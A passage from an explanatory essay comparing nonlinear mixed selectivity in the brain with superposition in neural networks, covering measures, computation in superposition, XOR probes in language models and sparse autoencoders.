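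Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also lowered ψ. Earlier research found that dropout can make neurons more polysemantic by encouraging the network to store features redundantly. So superposition can apparently decrease while polysemanticity increases, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

However, the measure can overestimate or underestimate superposition. In the earlier example of two neurons for "red" and "square", the dictionary also had an entry for red squares. If the three entries are equally active, ψ is 1.5, although there is no superposition. Rare features cause the opposite error because they contribute little activity. Suppose ten common features account for 99% of the activity and 100 rare ones share the remaining 1%. Then e^H is only about 10.8, so a layer of 20 neurons would have ψ = 0.54, even though it represents 110 features. This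 is a serious weakness because superposition should help most with rare features.

Measures of single neurons have a more basic limitation, which is that they can't show why a neuron is polysemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores how polysemantic each neuron is and finds much higher scores in a later layer of an image network than in an earlier one. It attributes the difference to the packing of complex concepts into fewer neurons. But rotating a layer can also make its neurons polysemantic, so the scores alone don't support that explanation. Human judgement can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for real neurons.

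None of these measures is ready for brain recordings. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) says it is still unclear whether brain activity is well described by sparse features added together in overlapping directions, and whether sparse autoencoders work well enough on such data. It also notes that some kinds of visual neuron, such as face-selective ones, are strikingly similar across individuals and species. This suggests that some prominent features reliably get their own neurons. The toy networks also gave their most important features their own neurons, so dedicated neurons for faces would not rule out superposition among less important features.

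### The tests compared

| Measurement | Nonlinear mixing predicts | Superposition predicts | Evidence so far | When the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | An interaction | Additive activity before a nonlinearity, often an interaction after it | Taylor and Xu found interactions but did not compare the explanations | A ReLU or firing threshold follows the sum |
| Dimensionality | More dimensions than an additive code allows | Few unused dimensions across varied natural inputs | Recordings support the first prediction; the second is an inference | There are few conditions or neurons, or the features are rare |
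| Coding level | Often near 0.1 for telling random patterns apart | A value that depends on how rare the features are and how many share a neuron | Theory supports the first prediction; the second is an inference | Nearly always, because the ranges overlap |
| Co-occurrence of features that share a neuron | Combinations that occur and matter for behaviour | Features that rarely occur together | Toy networks support the second prediction; the first is an inference | Mixing saves energy, or the "features" are parts of one broader feature |
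| Added width | Mixing continues as neurons add new combinations | Mixing declines once every feature has room | Small networks support the second prediction; the first is an inference | The network uses new neurons for new features |
| Readout | Combinations are easy to recover and conditions stay distinct | Single features are recoverable, with more errors when many are present | Calculations and toy models support both; the comparison in real populations is an inference | Responses to several objects change for other reasons, or the recording misses relevant neurons |

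## Can the same neurons do both?

A population of neurons can use both mechanisms, although the tests in the previous section look for one or the other. Coloured shapes offer a simple illustration of how the two fit together. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used them to compare four possible neural codes for objects. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses Thorpe's codes to distinguish composition, which represents an object by combining features such as its colour and shape, from superposition.

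### Four codes for coloured shapes

Suppose there are six colours and six shapes, which makes 36 objects, and each neuron is either on or off.

| Thorpe's name | How the code works | Neurons | Can a linear readout pick out all red objects? | Can it pick out any chosen set of objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One neuron per object | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-local | One neuron per colour and one per shape | 12 | Yes | No |
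| Semi-distributed | A pair of neurons for each colour, chosen from four, and the same for shapes | 8 | Yes | No |
| Highly distributed | An arbitrary pattern for each object | 6 | Usually not | No |

The semi-local code represents colour and shape compositionally, so a readout trained to detect red using red circles also works for red squares, and a seventh colour needs only one more neuron. But the code is additive, so no linear readout can select red circles and blue squares while rejecting red squares and blue circles.

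The local code can make that selection because each neuron responds to a combination of colour and shape. A neuroscientist who varied colour and shape would say that these neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity, while an interpretability researcher who regarded "red circle" as a single feature would say that each feature has its own neuron.

The highly distributed code gains the most from packing, since it needs only six neurons, but it lacks almost all the properties that make the other codes easy to read. The semi-distributed code combines packing with composition. If red activates neurons 1 and 2, a readout that adds their activity and has a threshold of 1.5 detects red, because every other colour activates at most one of the two. The code fails when several objects are in view. If green activates neurons 1 and 3 and yellow activates 2 and 4, a green object next to a yellow one activates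 all four neurons, and the readout wrongly detects red.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same patterns of activity. Twenty on-off neurons have 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. If features can occur in any combination, every combination needs its own pattern, so there is room for only 20 features. If combinations are limited, many patterns are left over for other features:

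| Features present at once | Most features that 20 neurons can represent |
|---|---|
| Any number | 20 |
| Up to three | 184 |
| Up to two | 1,447 |
| One at most | 1,048,575 |

These limits come from counting patterns, and a linear readout could recover far fewer features. Still, they show why features have to be sparse for a network to have both composition and superposition.

Nonlinear mixing uses the patterns in the opposite way. The local code uses 36 of about 69 billion possible patterns, while the highly distributed code uses 36 of 64. Leaving most patterns unused lets a linear readout separate the objects, but filling most of them takes fewer neurons. A population can't do both fully with the same features, but it can fit many combinations into a layer if few of them occur at once.

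### Computing combinations with shared neurons

The conjunction of two features, a and b, is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons a layer needs to make the conjunction of every pair of features available to linear readouts. The obvious solution has one neuron per pair, with the output ReLU(a + b − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

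If few features are present at once, each neuron can help compute many combinations of features. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so its output is the number of its features that are present minus one, or zero if none are. To read "dog AND car", a readout averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.1, and three features are present. About 100 neurons are connected to both "dog" and "car". Their average output is:

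| Present from the pair | Other features present | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0.03 |
| One | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1.1 |

The output in the first two rows is interference. When the picture contains a dog but not the other feature of the pair, a neuron fires if it is also connected to one of the other features in the picture. Averaging over 100 neurons keeps the result close to these values, with a typical deviation of 0.04 or less, so a threshold of about 0.65 separates the last row from the others. Each neuron contributes to about 5,000 conjunctions, and the layer computes about 50 times as many conjunctions as it has neurons.

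The connections don't have to be designed this way. Hänni and colleagues also proved that an ordinary layer with random, normally distributed weights and no bias very probably makes all the conjunctions readable. A version with weights of +1 and −1 shows why. For any two features a and b there are four kinds of neuron:

| Weights for a and b | Neither present | a only | b only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
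| +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracting those of the other neurons, and dividing by 2 gives 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The same four neurons also give exclusive-or, which is the sum of the outputs in the two middle rows.

Other features in the input add positive and negative amounts to every neuron, and these mostly cancel in the average. The remaining error is proportional to 1/√d for a layer of d neurons, apart from logarithmic factors, so an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² neurons. With three features present and weights of +1 and −1, 10,000 neurons give a typical error of about 0.05, and halving that error takes 40,000. The readout's scale also depends on how many features are present, so the proof assumes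 that this number is roughly constant or that extra layers correct for its variation.

The required width depends on the number of input features only through logarithmic factors, but these can be large. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the proofs has a factor of log⁸ n, which is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorem describes how width grows but is useless for estimating how wide a real layer should be.

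In these examples each input feature arrives separately. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width for n features grows as √n/ε², again ignoring logarithms. A network that repeats such computations over many layers must also keep errors from accumulating. Hänni and colleagues do this with correction layers, which requires a width of order n^(2/3) for a fixed number of active features. Small changes to the activity of GPT-2, an early language model, hardly affect its output, which they mention as weak evidence that it corrects errors too.

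### How similar is this to random expansion in the brain?

The random layer closely resembles the randomly connected neurons that could explain nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex. A single neuron could belong to either model, and in both, only the readout depends on the task.

The inputs in the 2013 experiment with two monkeys can also be seen as somewhat sparse, like those in superposition, even though every variable had a value on every trial. If each possible value counts as a feature, such as "object A came first", there are ten features (four first objects, four second objects and two tasks), and exactly three are present on each trial.

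Averaging over repeats of a condition reduces a brain's trial-to-trial noise but not interference, which is the same every time the same features occur together. Adding neurons reduces both kinds of error, as long as the noise in different neurons is mostly independent.

Scale makes the biggest difference. The layer with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons is ten times wider than its input, so a neuroscientist could correctly call it an expansion. It also has only about one neuron for every 50 conjunctions it makes readable, so an interpretability researcher would also be right to say that those conjunctions are in superposition.

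However, this flexibility is limited when there are many features. In the theory of mixed selectivity, a readout should ideally be able to group the conditions in every possible way, which was realistic for the 24 conditions in the monkey experiment. But choosing three features out of 1,000 gives about 166 million conditions, and a readout from ten thousand neurons can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible groupings, although nearly all the pairwise conjunctions are still readable. Hänni and colleagues similarly note that earlier mathematical work on random layers assumed fewer true features than dimensions.

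### How many neurons does it take to compute?

As explained earlier, the width a layer needs to store features can grow with only the logarithm of their number. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features requires a much wider layer.

The main task is defined by an ordered list of M pairs of features, and the network must output the conjunction of each pair in that order. The M pairs can be ordered in M! ways, and the weights must encode which order to use. That takes log₂(M!) bits, which is roughly M log₂ M. A square layer of d neurons has d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, d must be at least of order √(M log M). This lower bound also holds if the network is allowed some errors.

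The table assumes 8 bits per weight and one square layer. For comparison, it also lists a width large enough to store the same number of features with up to two present at once and an error below 0.5. This width comes from the formula in the section on superposition.

| Features | Enough to store them | Minimum to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 900 neurons | about 1,500 neurons |
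| 1 billion | about 1,300 neurons | about 60,000 neurons |
| 1 trillion | about 1,800 neurons | about 2.2 million neurons |

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that performs this computation with about √M log M neurons, close to the minimum. It works without error if at most two input features are present, and its outputs can feed another network of the same kind. Under the same assumptions, d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features. How much a network can compute is therefore better estimated from its number of weights than from its number of neurons.

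The limit still allows a lot of superposition. An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 176 million weights. At 8 bits each, they could specify at most about 58 million arbitrary conjunctions, or roughly 4,000 per neuron.

The two sets of results are compatible, although they seem to conflict. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so Adler and Shavit's bound suggests a width of roughly n for computing all of them, while Hänni and colleagues need only about √n. But computing all pairs is a single task, which takes very few bits to specify. Hänni and colleagues use the readouts to select a particular conjunction and don't count the readouts' weights. Adler and Shavit require the network itself to select the conjunctions and put each in its assigned place. Their bound applies to a network design that must be able to perform any task in the family, so a network built for one particular task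 may need far less width.

### Do trained networks compute like this?

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the conjunctions of 100 features. Usually, three features were present at once and the network had 1,000 neurons. Each neuron gave every feature one of two weights, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. Every neuron contributed to every conjunction. Training only the readout on top of random weights gave a similar solution.

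When ten or more features were present, the networks often did not compute conjunctions, especially in narrow layers. Some instead produced about 0.4(a + b), which is purely additive. This fits the idea that sharing neurons for computation requires sparse features.

The neurons remained shared even when there were enough to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own. This is a problem for the previous section's width test, which predicts that mixing caused by superposition should decline once every feature can have its own neuron. Spreading each conjunction over many neurons averages out the interference, and the training penalized large weights, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. A network can therefore share neurons because sharing works better than dedicating them, even when there is no shortage of neurons.

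In other experiments, the result depended heavily on the training objective. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a network that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues found that this network outperformed one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixture in the training target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

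*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revisited the task with this flaw removed. When trained on squared errors, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the errors, it handled all 100, with five to seven neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron.

The choice of power affects whether sharing neurons is better than ignoring some features. Suppose there are 100 features, ignoring a feature causes an error of 1, and sharing the neurons causes an error of e for every feature. Ignoring half the features gives a total error of 50 under either measure. Sharing gives 100e² or 100e⁴, so it is better when e is below 0.71 for squared errors, or below 0.84 for fourth powers. Language models train on neither measure, so it is hard to say what these results imply for them.

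*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that the same neurons represent both which features are present and how they combine, and offers some evidence from a real language model. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second component to predict what the autoencoder missed, partly from products of pairs of features. The second component reduced the error by 23%, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of the correction. The rest was linear, and an autoencoder with a larger dictionary might have captured it.

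Claflin also varied formality and emotion in a two-by-two design, as a neuroscientist would. Changing one component's activity had a non-additive effect on the model's word choices (p = 0.027). Claflin had picked that component from 7,500 because it was especially sensitive to the experimental conditions, so the result is suggestive at best and doesn't show how common such combinations are.

### Exclusive-or in language models

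Interpretability researchers train linear readouts, called linear probes, on a model's activity. If a language model represents two features, a probe can detect each of them, but it can detect their exclusive-or only if the model combines them nonlinearly. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, expected to find no such combination for unrelated features but found one in every case tested.

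In the main experiment, LLaMA-2-13B processed about 3,000 statements that placed a city in a country. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Marks trained probes on the model's activity at the final full stop. The probes classified held-out statements almost perfectly by whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. This combination has no obvious use in predicting text. An experiment with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" gave a similar result.

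The finding was surprising because probes often work in contexts they weren't trained on. If a probe for the first feature is trained only on data where the second feature is absent, the exclusive-or of the two features always matches the first feature, so training doesn't favor either signal. When the second feature is present, the exclusive-or reverses. If both signals are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe performs at chance.

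The probe still works in the new context if the exclusive-or signal is weaker than the single-feature signal. A probe that weights each signal by its strength gives a total of (1 + c²)a in the original context and (1 − c²)a in the new one, where c is the relative strength of the exclusive-or. For c = 0.3 these are 1.09a and 0.91a, so the probe is barely affected. Marks's data fit this explanation, since the single features accounted for much more of the variation in activity than their combination did.

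Newgas gives weight size as a reason for the imbalance. In the trained circuit for conjunctions, the weights needed to read exclusive-or are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for a single feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which favours the single feature.

Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. A probe that detects whether at least one feature is present gets three of the four cases right, so only accuracy above 75% counts as evidence. In the comments on Marks's post, one researcher reported at most 75% accuracy for a combination of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model. Others tested Pythia-70m, a very small model, at different points in its training and found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at step 16,000. Larger models may be better at this, but the tests were informal and also differed in their features and data.

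### Readable but unused

A model can make a combination of features readable without using it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that Marks's result might be an example, since random layers make conjunctions readable even though nothing later in a random network depends on them.

Marks tested a version of this idea by shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they no longer beat 75% on the exclusive-or, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation. But Marks had to learn a probe for 5,120 dimensions from about 2,400 statements, whereas Hänni and colleagues construct their readouts from the weights, so Marks's probe could have missed a weak signal. Another commenter found that random networks made exclusive-or readable when the input contained many copies of each feature, which is often true inside a transformer.

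The combination could also be a by-product of useful computation. If the same attention heads or neurons help compute both features, each feature's representation may change slightly when the other is present. A probe can detect that change even if it is only interference.

A third suggestion, from a commenter, is much closer to the theory of mixed selectivity. It compares the early layers of a transformer to a reservoir, a network that computes many arbitrary combinations of its inputs before anyone knows which will be useful. Later layers can pick out whatever the prompt requires, just as a mixed population in the prefrontal cortex could support tasks the animal has not learned yet. If this is right, deleting the unused combinations should leave familiar predictions intact but make the model worse at learning new tasks from a prompt. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this prediction.

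Other studies confirm that a successful probe is weak evidence that a model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the dictionary features that a probe weights most heavily with those that most affect the model's behaviour, and reports that the two sets overlapped only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image containing objects, but changing the activity there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activity in those parts did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from it.

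*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes trained without a penalty on large weights detected their target but often relied on directions that the network did not use. When the researchers chose a penalty by testing the effects of changing the network's activity, the probes mostly found directions that the network did use, and these had high variance. This is a reason to suspect that the model doesn't use Marks's exclusive-or, which has low variance. To test this directly, a researcher could reverse the exclusive-or signal, leave the signals for the two features unchanged, and check whether the model's predictions change.

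A linear readout that an experimenter trains on neural recordings may also find combinations that no downstream neuron uses. Dimensionality fell on trials where the monkeys made errors, which is better evidence that the brain uses these combinations than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation.

### Should a conjunction count as a feature?

Whether a layer is in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Take the three neurons a, b and ab that solved the exclusive-or problem with a tone and a light:

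| What counts as a feature | Features | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, light | 2 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus "both" | 3 | 1 |
| The same, plus "exactly one" | 4 | 1.33 |
| Every yes-or-no question about the two | 7 | 2.33 |

The last row counts a question and its opposite as one. A linear readout can answer all seven questions without error, so by the last two counts the layer holds more features than it has neurons. But it isn't saving any space, because "exactly one" is a + b − 2ab, and the network needs nothing more to represent it once it has a, b and ab.

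A sensible rule is therefore to leave out any feature that is a weighted sum of others already on the list. This limits the three neurons to three features. But it removes none of the conjunctions in the layer with 1,000 input features and 10,000 neurons, because none of them is a weighted sum of the other features. The inputs and all the pairs still add up to 500,500 features, or about 50 per neuron, and these features do interfere with each other.

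Most of those conjunctions may be useless, though. A driving system needs "red AND octagonal" to recognize a stop sign, and probably has no use for "red AND Tuesday". If later layers use only 5,000 of the conjunctions, the same layer has 6,000 useful features and 10,000 neurons:

| What counts as a feature | Features | More than the 10,000 neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 1,000 | No |
| Inputs and the conjunctions later layers use | 6,000 | No |
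| Inputs and all pairwise conjunctions | 500,500 | Yes |

The middle row is the most informative about what the network does but the hardest to measure. It also fits Olah's view of the local code for coloured shapes. A probe can detect red in that code by adding up the activity of the neurons for all the red objects, but Olah argues that the code has no feature "red", only features for particular objects.

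Counting conjunctions as features also increases the number of features present at once. Each conjunction is rarer than its parts, which makes it a good candidate for superposition. But ten features form 45 pairs when present together, and 100 form 4,950. A layer that represents its inputs well may therefore represent their combinations poorly.

The choice makes no difference for a small experiment. The 24 conditions in the monkeys' memory task allow at most 24 features that are not weighted sums of one another, far fewer than the 237 recorded neurons. But the choice can change the answer for a language model with thousands of features in each layer.

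## What goes wrong when the two are treated as one?

Researchers often use the two fields' terms side by side, sometimes with only a slash between them. This does little harm when the terms only describe how neurons respond, but it leads to mistakes when researchers take evidence for one explanation as evidence for the other.

### How researchers relate the two

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) says that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". Although the paper equates these two kinds of response, it doesn't equate their causes. It describes superposition as "related to, but not the same as polysemanticity", and says that superposition may explain some polysemantic neurons.

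Equating mixed selectivity with polysemanticity is imprecise even as a description, because the features of a polysemantic neuron are supposed to be unrelated. In the monkeys' memory experiment, the objects, their order and the task were all parts of one problem, and the prefrontal neurons were interesting because of how they responded to combinations of these.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want interpretability researchers to borrow methods from neuroscience, describe mixed selectivity as "a similar notion" to polysemanticity. They point out that neuroscientists value neurons that respond to several features because they make a population flexible, while interpretability researchers see them as an obstacle. They also report an emerging view that populations with polysemantic neurons are in superposition. Taken literally, this view means that researchers can infer superposition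 from the neurons' responses alone.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to brains in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They cite earlier reports of mixed selectivity, including the 2013 monkey study, and conclude that the cortex "may also encode meaningful features in superposition". They treat this as a hypothesis and test it, but a summary by Klindt and colleagues on a laboratory website states more directly that mixed selectivity "supports the hypothesis" of superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* also gives mixed selectivity in brains as a reason to assume superposition, but lists that assumption among those that still need testing.

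According to Shi and colleagues, the claimed advantage of mixed selectivity is higher dimensionality across task conditions, whereas superposition concerns how many features a decoder can recover from a layer of fixed width. They recommend comparing the feature statistics, the permitted readout and the target computation "rather than treating every neuron with multiple responses as the same phenomenon".

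### Does a multi-feature neuron show a shortage of neurons?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues soundly argue that a network representing more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons. But as the first section explained, a network can have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than it has neurons. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes the superposition hypothesis as the claim that polysemanticity arises from limited width. That is a reasonable hypothesis about a given network, but finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to confirm it.

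The experiments by Klindt and colleagues show how easy it is to make the reverse argument without noticing. They reasoned that if features are in superposition, some directions in activity space should be easier to interpret than single neurons. To find such directions, they grouped the activity patterns that images produced in a layer of 256 neurons and used the centre of each group. They then measured how similar the five images with the strongest activity along each direction looked. The directions scored better than the neurons. The same was true for 449 recording sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognizing objects. The groups found there included ones for faces, keyboard keys and round objects.

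This is good evidence that combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons in these data. But the test would also favour directions in the layer of two rotated neurons from the first section, which has two features and no overlap. One neuron responds equally to a dog alone and a car alone, so its top images would be a mixture. The direction (0.71, 0.71) responds with 1 to the dog and 0 to the car, so its top images would all show dogs.

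Two of the study's results also count against a shortage of neurons as the explanation. The scores were about the same with 128, 256 or 512 directions, so having more directions than neurons made little difference. Directions also scored higher than neurons in untrained networks, which have not learned any features to store. In the brain recordings, noise may also help explain why directions scored higher, because summing over many sites averages out some of the noise at each site.

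Klindt and colleagues also argue that natural images contain more possible features than a network has neurons. This is surely true, but a network does not have to represent them all, and the toy networks often dropped the less important ones. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from limited capacity rather than other causes.

### Does superposition give a linear readout new functions?

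Nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout compute functions that it could not compute from the separate variables. Superposition by itself does the opposite. If the hidden activity is h = Wf, a readout with weights v computes

v·h = (Wᵀv)·f

which is just another weighted sum of the features. A readout of the compressed activity can therefore do nothing that a readout of the features could not, and it can usually do less.

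Suppose an animal has to represent a tone, a light and a smell, each either present or absent. With one neuron for each, a linear readout can make 104 of the 256 groupings of the eight conditions, as in the cube example. Superposition could instead store the three features in a plane, as directions pointing to the corners of a triangle. The eight conditions then land on the six corners of a hexagon and its centre, where "none present" and "all present" coincide, and a linear readout can make only 38 of the groupings. Adding neurons for the products of pairs of features to the original three raised the number from 104 to 254.

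A superposed layer can still contribute to new functions if a nonlinearity follows it. Take two features stored in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and the two neurons that read them out:

| Features present | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the two neurons' outputs equals the exclusive-or of the features. The cancellation in the last row is interference if a later layer must identify which features are present, but it is the correct output if that layer must detect whether exactly one is present.

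The new function comes from the ReLUs, because the two neurons could compute the same thing with inputs from a separate neuron for each feature, without any shared dimension. This also weakens the diagnostic test that treated the merging of "both" with "neither" as a sign of superposition, since a network trained on exclusive-or might merge them however many neurons it had.

### Does high dimensionality mean more features than neurons?

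He et al. state in the same paragraph that nonlinear mixed selectivity makes populations high-dimensional and that superposed populations represent more features than they have dimensions. They do not combine the two statements, but a reader who equates mixed selectivity with superposition might conclude that a high-dimensional population must represent more features than it has neurons.

The mistake comes from comparing dimensionality with two different things. In the monkeys' memory task, an estimate of 24 dimensions was high compared with the eight that an additive code allows. It was low compared with the 237 recorded neurons. Superposition compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, and it can occur when both are small:

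| Population | Neurons | Dimensions, without offset | Features | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, light and their product | 3 | 3 | 2, or 3 with the product | No |
| 100 independent features with a neuron each | 100 | 100 | 100 | No |
| Five features in a pentagon | 2 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

In the 2023 study, Klindt and colleagues also found that the variance of a network's activity falls off across dimensions by the same power law as in visual cortex. Like the participation ratio, this resemblance does not show how many features share those dimensions.

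### What does a sparse dictionary find in a conjunctive code?

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activity as a sum of directions, so they suit a code in which features combine by addition. If a population also contains neurons that respond to combinations of features, the directions an autoencoder learns may not match the variables an experimenter would name.

Take the three neurons from the exclusive-or example, which fire at rates a (tone), b (light) and ab (both). Their activity is (0, 0, 0) with neither, (1, 0, 0) with the tone, (0, 1, 0) with the light and (1, 1, 1) with both. Training minimizes the squared error plus the λ penalty described earlier. For simplicity, let each entry's direction have length 1 and the dictionary have no constant offset. Three possible dictionaries represent "both" as follows:

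| Directions in the dictionary | Reconstruction of (1, 1, 1) | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2λ |
| One for each neuron | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3λ |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1)/√3 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.73λ |

The first dictionary corresponds to the two variables, and it has a higher error and a higher penalty than the last dictionary. Tilting its directions towards the third neuron would reduce the error but could not remove it, because ab is not a sum of separate contributions from a and b.

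No dictionary without an offset can reproduce the activity exactly at a lower penalty than the last one. Directions of length 1 must have strengths that add up to at least the length of the activity vector, which is √3 for "both", and the last dictionary reaches this minimum in every condition. A sparse autoencoder can also compute its entries from the activity x:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₃)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃)

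f₃ = √3 × x₃

When both the tone and the light are on, f₁ and f₂ are zero. The entries therefore mean "tone without light", "light without tone" and "both". No single entry represents the tone or the light, although the population started with a dedicated neuron for each. A researcher can still recover the tone by computing f₁ + f₃/√3, but has to know which entries to add.

The entry for "both" does not show that the population computes a conjunction either. As in the earlier example with "red" and "square", the penalty can produce such an entry even when the population has only neurons a and b. In a dictionary with "tone only", "light only" and "both", adding the first two entries gives exclusive-or, which no linear readout of the two neurons can compute. A researcher who trains a probe on the dictionary's entries could therefore attribute the autoencoder's computation to the network.

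The directions do distinguish the two populations. Subtracting the contributions of "tone only" and "light only" from that of "both" leaves (1, 1) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (0, 0) in the two-neuron population. In the three-neuron population, it leaves (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1), which is the product neuron's activity. This is the additivity check from the first section, applied to a dictionary.

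Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, describe the same problem in language models. An additive dictionary can represent "Starbucks" with a dedicated entry, which hides its parts, or with entries for "star" and "coffee", which cannot distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. Their solution is to let the decoder use products of entries. For the three neurons, such a decoder needs only two entries:

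x̂ = f₁(1, 0, 0) + f₂(0, 1, 0) + f₁f₂(0, 0, 1)

Now f₁ is the tone, f₂ is the light, and the reconstruction is exact. However, allowing products does not guarantee this result. The penalty for "both" is 2λ here but only 1.73λ with a dedicated entry, so training may still produce the dedicated entry if the dictionary has room for it.

Koromilas and colleagues tested the method on four language models. The entries' F1 score for identifying known properties of text rose by about 8% on average. The strength of the learned products barely correlated with how often two entries were active together (0.06), which suggests the products did not simply record co-occurrence. But the reconstruction error was about the same as for ordinary dictionaries. If products made up much of what ordinary dictionaries miss, including them should have lowered the error.

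Autoencoders can fail to recover features even when the features are purely additive. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) treats its negative result as a measure of the gap between what sparse coding can recover in principle and what autoencoders recover in practice. Shi and colleagues also cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. An autoencoder with good scores may therefore have found few of the network's features.

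### What does separating the features throw away?

Separating superposed features undoes a compression. In the example with h = f₁ − f₂, a researcher can read out the two features and rebuild h from them, and the rebuilt value equals the original in all four conditions. A later layer that receives it produces the same output as before.

Separating a conjunction into its parts can remove the computation that made it useful. Suppose a researcher decides that the three neurons a, b and ab represent only a tone and a light, and replaces their activity with the sum of those two parts, (a, b, 0). The readout for exclusive-or computes a + b − 2ab and has a threshold of 0.5. When the tone and the light are both on, its total is now 2 instead of 0, so it wrongly reports that only one of them is on.

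Variance explained, the usual measure of a reconstruction, would hardly reflect this. If the tone and the light are each on 5% of the time, independently of each other, the simplified activity still explains about 97% of the variance. The readout fails on only 0.25% of inputs, but those are all the inputs with both on. To find out whether a simplification has removed a computation, researchers should therefore test it on the rare combinations.

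Similar trouble can arise in comparisons between networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* shows that common measures of similarity depend on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has. For two networks that store the same n features in m neurons along independent random directions, the expected similarity is roughly

m/(m + n + 1)

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, this is about 0.09, even though the networks represent exactly the same things. The paper recommends comparing the recovered features instead, which makes sense if superposition causes the difference.

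When neurons mix variables nonlinearly, comparing populations only by the individual variables they encode can hide a real difference. Suppose one population has neurons for a, b, c and the product ab, and another has neurons for a, b, c and the product bc. Both encode the same three variables, but a linear readout can compute the exclusive-or of a and b only from the first population, and the exclusive-or of b and c only from the second.

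### The case for one framework

The two fields still have reason to work together. Both reject the idea that each concept generally has its own neuron, and both look for directions in the activity of whole populations. They can also learn from each other's data. An earlier study of 159 neurons in a face area of the monkey brain concluded that single neurons represent separate, interpretable properties of faces. When Klindt and colleagues reanalysed the recordings, they found that directions combining several neurons matched such properties even better than single neurons did.

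In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) propose a theory for both brains and artificial networks. It starts from a theorem that networks trained to classify objects can recover the variables behind their inputs up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding then separates the variables, and tests of interpretability are used to check the result because the true variables are unknown. As an illustration, they added an image network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activity for a picture of both, and ten further examples showed similar additivity.

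The theorem assumes, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables. It therefore does not cover a layer with fewer dimensions than variables, which is the case that matters most for superposition. Their definition of superposition is also broader than the usual one, because it requires only a linear code in which some directions overlap. This can happen even when there are enough dimensions for every variable, so finding superposition of this kind in a brain area would not show that the area had too few neurons.

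A framework for both explanations would also need terms for combinations:

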